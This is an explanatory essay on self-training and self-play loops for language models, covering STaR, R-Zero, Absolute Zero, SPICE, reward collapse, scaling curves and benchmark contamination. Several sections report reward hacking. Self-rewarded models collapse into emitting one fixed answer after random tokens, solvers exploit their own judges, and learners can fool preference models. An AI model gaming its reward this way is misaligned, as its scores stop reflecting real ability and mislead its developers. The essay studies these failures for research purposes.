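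One possible difference in kind is whether training would still work without the human text. AlphaGo Zero and Minimo learn without any, while R1-Zero and Absolute Zero would fail. This difference is real and has a yes-or-no answer, but it depends on the environment as much as on the learner. Random moves in Go still produce a winner, Minimo's software allows only well-formed statements, and every program in Cowsik and colleagues' language runs. In each case, people had designed a setting in which an untrained network could make a valid attempt. Valid attempts are harder to produce in Python or on olympiad problems, and pretraining makes up for that.

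Pretraining on human text could instead be a difference only in the amount of human input, though a very large one. AlphaGo Zero received the rules of Go and a search method, while DeepSeek-V3-Base received 14.8 trillion tokens, but other systems could fall between them. Science X describes an experiment in which pretraining on generated programs helped a model learn faster when it was later trained on real data, so a developer could replace some of the human text and keep the rest.

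The argument against comparing language models with AlphaGo Zero holds only if pretraining on human text limits how capable the models can become. The experiments show that language models depend on human data and AlphaGo Zero did not, but they don't show such a limit. The original AlphaGo also depended on human games.

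## Self-improvement, bootstrapping and why closed loops stall

AlphaGo Zero kept getting stronger over 40 days of playing against itself. Language models that train on their own output usually stop improving much sooner, often within a few hundred updates, and some end up far worse than they started. The same base model can improve steadily or collapse depending on what checks its answers and where its next problems come from, so dependence on human pretraining doesn't explain these failures.

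### Five related terms

Self-improvement is a gain in a model's ability from training on its own outputs or experience. Bootstrapping repeats this, with each round's model producing the training data for the next. Distillation trains on another model's outputs instead, and self-play requires a version of the learner to fill a second role. Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, means a system improves the process by which it improves.

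Bootstrapping always includes self-improvement, but otherwise each of these can occur without the others.

| Case | Self-improvement | Bootstrapping | Distillation | Self-play | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trains once on its own correct answers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A model does this for several rounds | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A small model trains on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | No | No | Yes | No | No |
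| A rock-paper-scissors player cycles forever against its latest version | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A model designs a better training method for its successor, which learns from human text and designs a better method still | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The historical model for bootstrapping is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which *STaR* (2022) introduced almost three years before R1-Zero. It needs problems with known answers, but no worked solutions apart from a few examples for the prompt. A round has four steps:

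1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
2. The training code keeps the solutions whose answers match the stored ones.
3. For each problem it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. This step is called rationalization.
4. The original model trains on the solutions that survived, and the improved model starts the next round.

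*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the last step as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model wrote the demonstrations. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, STaR brought GPT-J to 72.5%, close to the 73% of a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K's word problems, GPT-J got 3.1% right when prompted to reason, 5.8% after training on the answers alone, and 10.7% with STaR.

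Only 28.7% of the GSM8K training problems contributed to that result. The model produced no usable solution to the rest, so it couldn't learn from them, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. STaR is bootstrapping but not self-play, and people wrote every problem and answer it used.

People disagree about whether self-play is recursive self-improvement. One view is that self-play only generates data, so the answer depends on how the system uses it. A program improves itself recursively if it analyzes its games, works out which ways of thinking led to wins and adopts them, but not if a fixed algorithm turns the games into weight updates, because then the program doesn't control how it learns. The other view is that self-play qualifies because a better player generates better games, which in turn produce a better player, with no outside source of training data.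 On this view, AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman this way, is one of the clearest examples of recursive self-improvement.

AlphaGo Zero's data improved along with its play, but its learning algorithm never changed, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of recursive self-improvement. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, treats self-play as a standard example of self-improvement and defines self-improvement as recursive if the system's outputs come back as inputs of the same kind. Absolute Zero seems to meet this definition, since the model writes tasks and then reads them as input when it solves them. AlphaGo Zero probably doesn't, because it outputs moves and takes in positions, and the rules of Go convert one into the other, but it improved much further than Absolute Zero. Neither definition helps much in predicting how long a loop will keep working.

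### Can a model learn anything from itself?

There is a general argument that it can't. Write $W$ for the facts about the world, $\theta$ for a model's weights and $\theta'$ for its weights after it has trained on text that it generated itself. The new weights depend on the world only through the old ones, so a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

$$I(W;\theta')\le I(W;\theta).$$

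Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another. However the model rewrites its own knowledge, the result can't contain more information about the world than the model had at the start.

The theorem is correct, but it ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. The number 8,633 has exactly two prime factors, 89 and 97, and anyone who knows the number has, in the theorem's sense, all the information about its factors. Finding them by trying one prime after another still takes 24 divisions. Someone who does the divisions and writes down the result has learned something useful, even though no information came from outside.

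*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on training new models with the output of old ones, illustrates this with chess. Everything in a game played by the chess engine Stockfish follows from the rules and a search that a short program could carry out, given enough time. Yet a language model trained on records of such games can play decent fast chess without searching, because it has absorbed the results of Stockfish's computation. AlphaGo Zero absorbed the results of its own search in the same way, which is why it could improve so much without any information about Go beyond the rules.

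The objection still holds for facts that don't follow from information already in a model's weights, such as yesterday's temperature in Paris. But it doesn't apply to STaR or R1-Zero, because an answer key provides information that the weights may not contain.

The other reply is that checking can be easier than solving. Confirming that 89 and 97 are the factors of 8,633 takes one multiplication. A model can use this gap by guessing many times and keeping the guesses that pass the check. If it gets a problem right 20% of the time, it has about a 97% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. An exact verifier will pick out the correct answer, and the model can train on it.

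Without a verifier, the model might take a vote among its attempts and treat the most common answer as correct. Suppose 20% of its attempts give the right answer, 35% give the same wrong answer, and the other 45% are scattered over many other answers. In 16 attempts, the right answer appears 3.2 times on average and the common wrong answer 5.6 times. The right answer appears more often than that wrong one only about 16% of the time. Adding attempts makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer, even though it also makes it more likely that a verifier would have a correct answer to find.

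A model can sometimes act as its own verifier. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25 takes some searching, but checking that 25 + 3 × 7 = 46 is easy. The model wrote solutions and judged them itself. Around step 200 its judgements became less accurate as the solver began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A small instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% correct to more than 80%. Its untuned base version was less reliable and learned with only one of the two checking prompts.

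### What a closed loop needs

A closed loop receives no new information from outside after training starts. Schaul imagines an observer who measures such a system's performance but can't send the results back in. The system needs three things to keep improving by the observer's standard.

- Feedback has to be informative and has to stay in line with what the observer cares about. Reinforcement learning can correct a model's behaviour, but it can't correct the reward that it learns from.
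- Coverage means that the data stays broad enough. A self-improving system determines what it practises, so it can easily stop practising something that the observer will test.
- Scale means enough computing power and memory. Schaul treats shortages of these as temporary and concentrates on the other two.

One of Schaul's examples is a system with a proof checker, a list of mathematical conjectures and a growing collection of lemmas it has proposed. It earns a point for each new proof the checker accepts. The observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when Schaul wrote. Nothing prevents the system from eventually finding one, because a proof follows from axioms it already has. Schaul argues that, with good feedback and coverage, a closed system could go far beyond its starting knowledge.

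In Go, the rules give perfect feedback because they always determine who won. Coverage is less certain, and early checkers and Go programs taught themselves a terrible strategy from a narrow set of positions. Good feedback and coverage are both harder to get in language. Schaul points out that predicting text gives reliable feedback only on text that already exists, while asking people for their preferences opens the loop. Training a model to imitate those preferences closes the loop again, but the learner can find ways to fool that model.

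These conditions are hard to dispute, partly because they nearly restate what success would require. A developer can't use them to predict whether a particular reward will stay reliable for 10,000 steps. They are more useful for diagnosing loops that have stalled, because in most cases either the reward stopped tracking correctness or the loop stopped producing problems the model could learn from.

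### Rewards that a model gives itself

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues isolated the problem of feedback by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on human-written problems without the answers. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, and each solution whose answer matched the most common one earned a reward of 1.

At first this worked about as well as training with the real answers. The model's accuracy roughly doubled on three competition exams held back for testing. But when the model trained on about 17,000 problems from the DAPO collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with the real answers kept improving. The same thing happened with an easier set of problems when training continued beyond two passes.

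The collapsed model earned extremely high reward. It had learned to write a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Always giving the same answer is an optimal strategy when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, which would preserve the model's peak performance but not raise it.

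He and colleagues tested whether a better reward of this kind could avoid the collapse. They compared five rewards, based either on agreement among answers or on measures of the model's confidence, and tuned the settings for each. All five helped at first and failed later, in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting lasted longer, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

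Their mathematical analysis explains why the early gains and the later collapse have the same cause. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for departing from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, the new share would be

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

In the earlier example, the most common answer is wrong and has a 35% share. If $e^{1/\beta}=2$, that share rises to 52%, 68% and 81% over three rounds, while the right answer's share falls from 20% to 15%, 10% and 6%. Real updates change the shares less than this, but as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more common, its share approaches 100%. If the majority answer had been right, the same process would have made the model almost perfectly reliable on that problem.

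He and colleagues call this sharpening. They tested it by training a model separately on each of 25 problems, with its own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Sharpening can improve a model even when the training answers are wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always incorrect. Training on them still raised its scores on other problems, perhaps because greater confidence helps wherever the model's first choice is right. Training on 512 or more problems always caused a collapse within 600 steps, but training on 32 or 128 never did, probably because a model can memorise answers to a few dozen problems without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

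### R-Zero's early peak

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) must generate its own problems as well as its own answers. It starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver. In each round, the proposer is trained to write questions on which the solver's answers split about evenly, and then produces 8,000 candidate questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer is stored as the correct one. A question enters the solver's training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the stored answer.

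Three rounds raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 42.6 to more than 49, but further rounds lowered the score. Smaller models peaked sooner, and one with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, which was only 15 updates long.

The method tends to make its own labels less accurate, because it looks for questions the solver answers inconsistently, where a vote is least reliable. VentureBeat reported that as the proposer found harder questions, the share of correct labels, judged against a much stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Huang acknowledged to the outlet that this is a fundamental problem for the approach. Bad labels may not be the whole explanation, though, because the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when more than a third of its labels were wrong.

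The questions also became less varied. When Yu and colleagues repeated the R-Zero experiment, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions grew longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs regardless of what they ask. R-Zero penalises repetition, and removing the penalty lowered the mathematics average by about three points, but even with the penalty the proposer's questions became less varied.

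### Filtering the problems

Most attempts to prevent collapse have changed the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of problems admitted to the loop matters more than the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and predict their outputs, much as Absolute Zero does. They also used a similar filter to reject programs that crashed or gave different outputs on two runs.

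They varied the filter and the rewards separately. The solver earned its reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. They repeated everything in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the artificial language.

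| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |

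A solver that never saw a true output learned almost as well as one that did, as long as the filter was on. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed, including those that rewarded true outputs. Pu and colleagues explain that the training set had filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous, for example because Python may print the members of a set in a different order each time. A stored output is a poor check on an answer if the program could have printed something else.

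Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. In the artificial language, however, rewarding true outputs prevented a collapse even without the filter, because the language doesn't allow ambiguous programs. A reliable reward therefore works without a filter if the problems are guaranteed to make sense.

A filter is also probably not always enough. Rewarding agreement made Shafayat and colleagues' model collapse after between 6,400 and 9,600 DAPO problems. Those problems came from people and had definite answers, so the kind of ambiguity that this filter removes was not the cause. Pu's solvers saw at most 5,600 problems (eight per step for up to 700 steps). The filtered runs might also have collapsed if they had continued, or the model's most common answer may be right more often when the task is to predict a program's output.

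A leaky filter can harm training before the test score drops much. When Pu and colleagues let in 5% of the programs that should have failed, the solver's agreement with itself began to diverge from its real accuracy during training, but its test score only fell from 67.4% to 66.8%. The test score was still 65.1% when 20% of the bad programs got through, but it fell to 0.4% when 40% did.

Even with the strict filter, the loop eventually stalled. The run that rewarded true outputs improved quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. It then improved slowly by practising on old ones until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Late in a similar run, under 1% of the proposer's output entered the training set. The proposer had run out of new problems at a useful level of difficulty, which is a failure of coverage rather than feedback.

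### Measuring what is left to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) focus on this second kind of stall in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that many systems described as self-evolving are only doing self-play. In their terms, a loop sustains self-evolution if the data it generates contains more learnable information with each round.

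Learnable information is the part of the data that a particular learner can turn into reusable knowledge. Ordinary entropy can't measure it, because a million coin tosses have very high entropy and nothing to teach. Liu and colleagues use a recent measure called epiplexity. Imagine compressing the data $X$ by first describing a model $P$ that predicts it, then recording whatever the model fails to predict. Among all the models that fit within a given size and computing budget, take the one that makes the total shortest:

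$$P^*=\arg\min_P\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The epiplexity is the length of the model's own description, $|P^*|$. The remainder looks like noise to a learner with that budget, although one with a larger budget might find a pattern in it.

In practice, Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data. They add up the model's prediction error on each token when it first sees it, then subtract the trained model's total error on the same tokens. Suppose the errors on four tokens are 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits at first, and 2 bits each after training. The total falls from 14 bits to 8, so the model has learned 6 bits' worth of structure. A coin toss adds nothing because the error is 1 bit both before and after training, and a sum the model already knows adds nothing because the error is near zero both times.

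They applied this to the three types of task in Absolute Zero. Induction tasks, in which the solver has to write a program from examples, contained much more learnable information than tasks in which it has to work out an input or an output. This fits Absolute Zero's finding that removing induction tasks noticeably lowered the score. They then ran the self-play loop for several rounds. The amount of learnable information fluctuated instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became more alike.

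The experiments are small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few people have tested the measure. It also doesn't show whether the structure in the data is worth learning, so elaborate rules for an invented card game could score very highly. The measure does partly answer Brown's multiplication objection, because ever longer multiplications add difficulty but little that is new to learn.

Their contrast between self-play and self-evolution is less helpful as terminology, because self-play describes how a loop is built and sustained self-evolution describes how well it works. AlphaGo Zero's loop was self-play, and it kept producing useful data for weeks. If someone fixed Absolute Zero so that its learnable information grew in every round, it would still be self-play, because one model would still fill both roles.

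### What restores progress, and whether it has to be human

A loop whose reward has gone wrong needs something that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Python can check a program's output and Lean can check a proof, so people don't have to judge each answer. Neither checker becomes less reliable as the model improves.

New problems are harder to get without human help. Liu and colleagues recommend that a system look for outside material suited to its current weaknesses, since a fixed collection also runs out eventually. One source of such material is the web documents used in SPICE, although these are a fixed set. Another is the human examples that R-Few, a version of R-Zero, shows its proposer. With about 2,300 examples, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero, and its questions also stayed varied. The experiment shows that human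 examples delay the plateau, but the solver trained for only 100 steps, which is too few to show that they remove it.

The new material doesn't need to include answers. *RemoteZero* (2026) describes a model that improves at interpreting aerial and satellite images without labelled examples. On a fixed set of questions, its test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, and was levelling off. When the team repeatedly doubled the pool of unlabelled questions, the model kept improving, which suggests that the limit was the supply of questions rather than the method.

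Access to outside information isn't enough by itself to prevent stalling. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that can use a search engine, yet they improved only slightly after about the first 50 steps. And some loops keep improving for longer than expected without any outside data. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images the system generates itself, reports that accuracy was still rising after five rounds. Five rounds is not many, but R-Zero's models had begun to decline by then.

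The missing information doesn't have to come from people. A game's rules can supply both feedback and new situations, and a laboratory instrument could supply facts that nobody has written down. Language models have mostly relied on people for new material because human writing is the largest available collection of varied problems. Even R-Few's examples came from a collection that other researchers had gathered from the web.

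## What the distinction changes when progress is measured

A training loop that can make its own useful problems improves about as fast as its owner can pay for computing power, while one that needs new problems and checkers from people can improve only as fast as people write them. Forecasters have to decide which of these describes language models. Game programs are an example of what to expect when computing power is the only limit.

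### What game curves predict

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against one another and gave each an Elo rating. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, its predicted chance of winning is

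$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

Elo ratings have no natural zero. Jones set zero at the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, so each rating measures the distance from perfect play.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of computing power stayed flat at the level of random play, then climbed steadily, then flattened out at perfect play. During the climb, ten times the computing power added about 500 points, so doubling it added about 150. By the formula, a 150-point lead means winning 70% of games (Jones calls it two in three). Curves fitted to small boards also predicted the curves for larger ones. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago also grow with the logarithm of computing power.

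Some forecasters think language models follow the same kind of curve. Mathematics and programming would be like small boards, where scores start rising early, and writing fiction would be like a large board, where they start rising later. If so, a company whose scores had started to rise could expect them to keep rising as it bought more chips.

Nobody knows what board size fiction would correspond to. In Hex, each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven, or by about 118,000 from 3×3 to 9×9. Better methods also change how much computing power a given level of play requires. If playing strength rose with computing power at the same rate in Go as in Hex, the 40-fold reduction in computing power that Jang described to Dwarkesh would be equivalent to a gain of about 800 points.

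The more serious difficulty is that training on Hex is limited only by computing power, while R1-Zero also had a fixed set of problems. Each game of Hex produces new positions, and the rules always determine who won. R1-Zero went through its problems about 1.6 times. With ten times the computing power and no new problems, it would have gone through them about 16 times and spent more and more of its attempts on problems it could already solve every time.

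### How fast people can supply problems

In about two years, AI companies' spending on outside data rose to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. They also spend tens of billions on computing power, and by some guesses around a fifth of that goes to generating data. Their total spending on data is therefore considerably higher than what they pay outside suppliers.

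More money may not speed up the delivery of training environments. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds them for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits this work. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. People skilled at such attacks have to design the tasks, and the number available to hire is limited. McIntyre warned that working too quickly produces "slop". A company that sells environments benefits from saying that good ones are scarce, but it also benefits from promising quick delivery, so the warning deserves some weight.

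Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, expects the shortage to matter less over time. People learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible, and Davidson thinks AI systems that automate AI research could discover how to achieve it. A model that learned that efficiently might need only a small amount of human data in each new field. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to train on them would fail.

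For programming and mathematics, the experiments so far favour Davidson, since the model-written tasks in SPADE and Explorer-Zero were nearly as useful as human-made ones, or more useful. But both systems still relied on documents or apps that people had made, and they provide little evidence about running a chip factory, where no program can quickly check whether a decision was right.

A developer can find out whether computing power or the supply of problems limits progress by changing one at a time. If scores rise with more computing power on the same problems, the game curves are a reasonable guide, at least for a while. If scores rise only when the developer adds problems, a forecast should be based on the supply of problems. The satellite-image model in RemoteZero is an example of the second case, because it levelled off until its developers added questions.

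### The human input in four systems

The same approach can show how much of a result comes from self-play if the developer first lists everything people supplied. The table lists these inputs for four systems, using the Qwen2.5-7B version of Absolute Zero and the Qwen3-4B version of SPICE. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure for these two models' pretraining text, which is an upper limit for the whole Qwen family, not a count for either model.

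| Human input | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | None | 14.8 trillion tokens | Up to 36 trillion tokens | Up to 36 trillion tokens |
| Demonstrations after pretraining | None | None | None | None |
| Problems | None; every game starts from an empty board | 80,000 to 88,000 by the published list, about 208,000 by the training details | One trivial program | 20,000 documents, no questions |
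| Answers and verifiers | One scoring rule | Stored answers and test cases | Python, an equality test and a two-run check for consistent output | Answers in the documents and a program that compares answers |
| Environment | Rules, board symmetries, tree search with 1,600 simulations per move | Prompt, format reward, limit on answer length | Three task types, prompts, reward formula | Two question formats, prompts, reward formula |

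For many commercial models, including the one that disproved the unit distance conjecture, much of the column would read "not disclosed".

The table can't show how much each input contributed, because a small input can have a large effect. SPICE's documents contain at most 120 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the pretraining text, but removing them lowered the score noticeably.

### Varying one input at a time

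To measure what self-play adds, a developer could start three runs from the same base model and give each the same computing budget. The first would train on human-written problems. The second would use a frozen copy of the base model as the proposer, to test how useful machine-written problems are. The third would train the proposer alongside the solver, and comparing it with the second would show the effect of self-play.

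Any measure of training compute has to include the computation used by the proposer. In SPICE, the proposer gets up to 1,024 attempts at writing a valid question from a document, while the solver makes eight attempts at the question. Two runs with the same number of training steps could therefore use very different amounts of compute. The models also need to be tested with the same amount of compute. In Hex, ten times the training improved play about as much as 15 times the search during play, so a poorly trained program could look strong if it were allowed more search.

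Liu and colleagues came fairly close to this design with SPICE, running the competing methods themselves on the same base models. But SPICE differs from Absolute Zero in subject matter, reward and verifier, so its higher scores don't show which difference was responsible. Their experiments that changed one part of SPICE are more informative. The table compares the effect of the question format with the already described effects of the documents and the reward formula. All scores are averages for Qwen3-4B.

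| What changed | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 40.7 without | 43.9 with | 3.2 |
| Question format | 42.0 with multiple choice only | 44.9 with both formats | 2.9 |
| Proposer's reward formula | 40.7 with Absolute Zero's | 44.9 with SPICE's | 4.2 |

Changing the reward formula affected the score more than removing 20,000 documents did. People also chose the formula, although it wouldn't normally count as human data. Differences of about a point are weak evidence here, since the paper reports SPICE's score on this model as 43.9 in one comparison and 44.9 in another.

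Pretraining text is the hardest input to vary, because doing so usually means training a new base model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) avoids this by using OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points during pretraining. Two of these copies each scored 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems. After reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

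The two copies had the same architecture and number of parameters but were trained on different amounts and kinds of text. Their scores before reinforcement learning did not predict how differently they would respond to it. A comparison between self-play and human-written problems can therefore be badly misleading if the two runs start from different base models, even ones with equal scores.

### Scores that rise without progress

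In self-play, the most readily available score is the win rate against an earlier version, but it can be very misleading. Suppose each new version of a program wins two out of three games against the previous one. That is a gain of about 120 Elo points, so adding up the gains puts version 10 about 1,080 points above version 1, which implies it would win 99.8% of their games. But in a game with cycles like rock-paper-scissors, version 10 might be no better than version 1. Checking this requires playing the two against each other, and then playing version 10 against opponents from outside the training loop, as Jones did with MoHex.

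Proposer and solver training has a similar problem. SPICE rewards the proposer most when the solver succeeds half the time, so a solver that improves steadily might still get about half its questions right throughout training. Liu and colleagues therefore tested later solvers on questions from a frozen proposer.

Benchmarks avoid this circularity, but people wrote them too. A method that trains without human-written problems is usually tested on exams and textbook questions. This is a sensible way to check whether its skills are useful to people, but it also means human judgement can enter training indirectly, whenever a developer uses benchmark scores to choose between reward formulas or decide when to stop training.

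Many benchmarks are also small. An AIME has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds about 0.28 points to the average that Zhao and colleagues report for Absolute Zero. Its 1.8-point lead over models trained on curated problems equals six or seven such answers.

A score also depends on the program that marks the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the correct one but written differently. How a program extracts the final answer from a response can also change scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

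### Coin-toss rewards

Rewards unrelated to correctness can produce misleading gains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They kept the training problems the same and changed the reward. In one run, each answer earned 1 or 0 at random.

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
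|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right, so the ability behind the gain must have come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training brought out something the model had learned in pretraining. Rewards unrelated to correctness generally failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. They also helped Qwen much less on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after its pretraining data ended. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and gains from the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

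Shao and colleagues found that training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code more often as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, more than 90% contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using code in every answer would have added only 11.5. The increase in code can therefore explain part of the 21.4-point gain, but probably not most of it.

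Some of the reported gain may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported scores for the starting model well below those from standard evaluations. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives the starting score here as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% elsewhere. Measured from the higher score, the coin-toss gain falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning may have been the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. These corrected gains are approximate because the higher starting score came from a different test set-up.

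### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised the benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (another school contest) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
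| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each one. This is very hard to explain without memorisation, especially since the ability disappears on newer problems.

To test whether memorisation explained the effect of random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. This is good evidence for memorisation, but unlike MATH-500, the new problems were long calculations with many decimal places, and the reward gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might instead have failed because the model had fewer useful habits for this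 kind of task.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) addresses why Qwen2.5 scored so poorly before training if it had already memorised the answers. It argues that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

GRPO's limits on each update could cause such a switch. With random rewards, the updates that raise a token's probability and those that lower it cancel on average. But above GRPO's upper limit, 1.2 times the old probability, only the downward updates take effect. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach that limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is 1.02. It therefore avoids the extra downward updates, while the matching lower limit, 0.8 times the old probability, still keeps it from falling too far. Tokens that the model already strongly favours, such as those in a memorised solution, would tend to become even more likely.

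Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this mechanism in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limits affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. Removing the limits often improved the results, and keeping them could make the model worse.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. Before dividing by the standard deviation, correct rewards would give those answers a total advantage of

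$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

They calculate how much of this signal is lost, on average, when the rewards are random. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. But their formula for the loss is the same as the formula above, so random rewards destroy the whole signal on average, for strong and weak models alike. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. This may explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but it doesn't explain why those models improve.

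Chen and colleagues' experiments are a better argument than the theory. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before the run became unstable. The team concludes that memorisation can't account for the effect, but acknowledges that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. One member of the team also works at Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

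### Gains on problems nobody had seen

Mao and colleagues used generated problems, so their results are stronger evidence that memorised answers aren't the whole explanation. They compared a copy of OLMo-2 from the end of ordinary pretraining with one from the start of mid-training, a later stage that uses carefully selected text and more task-focused material. Both copies trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each.

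| Source of the answers | Model trained | Starting score | Mean gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining copy | Pretraining copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining copy | Mid-training copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training copy | Pretraining copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training copy | Mid-training copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

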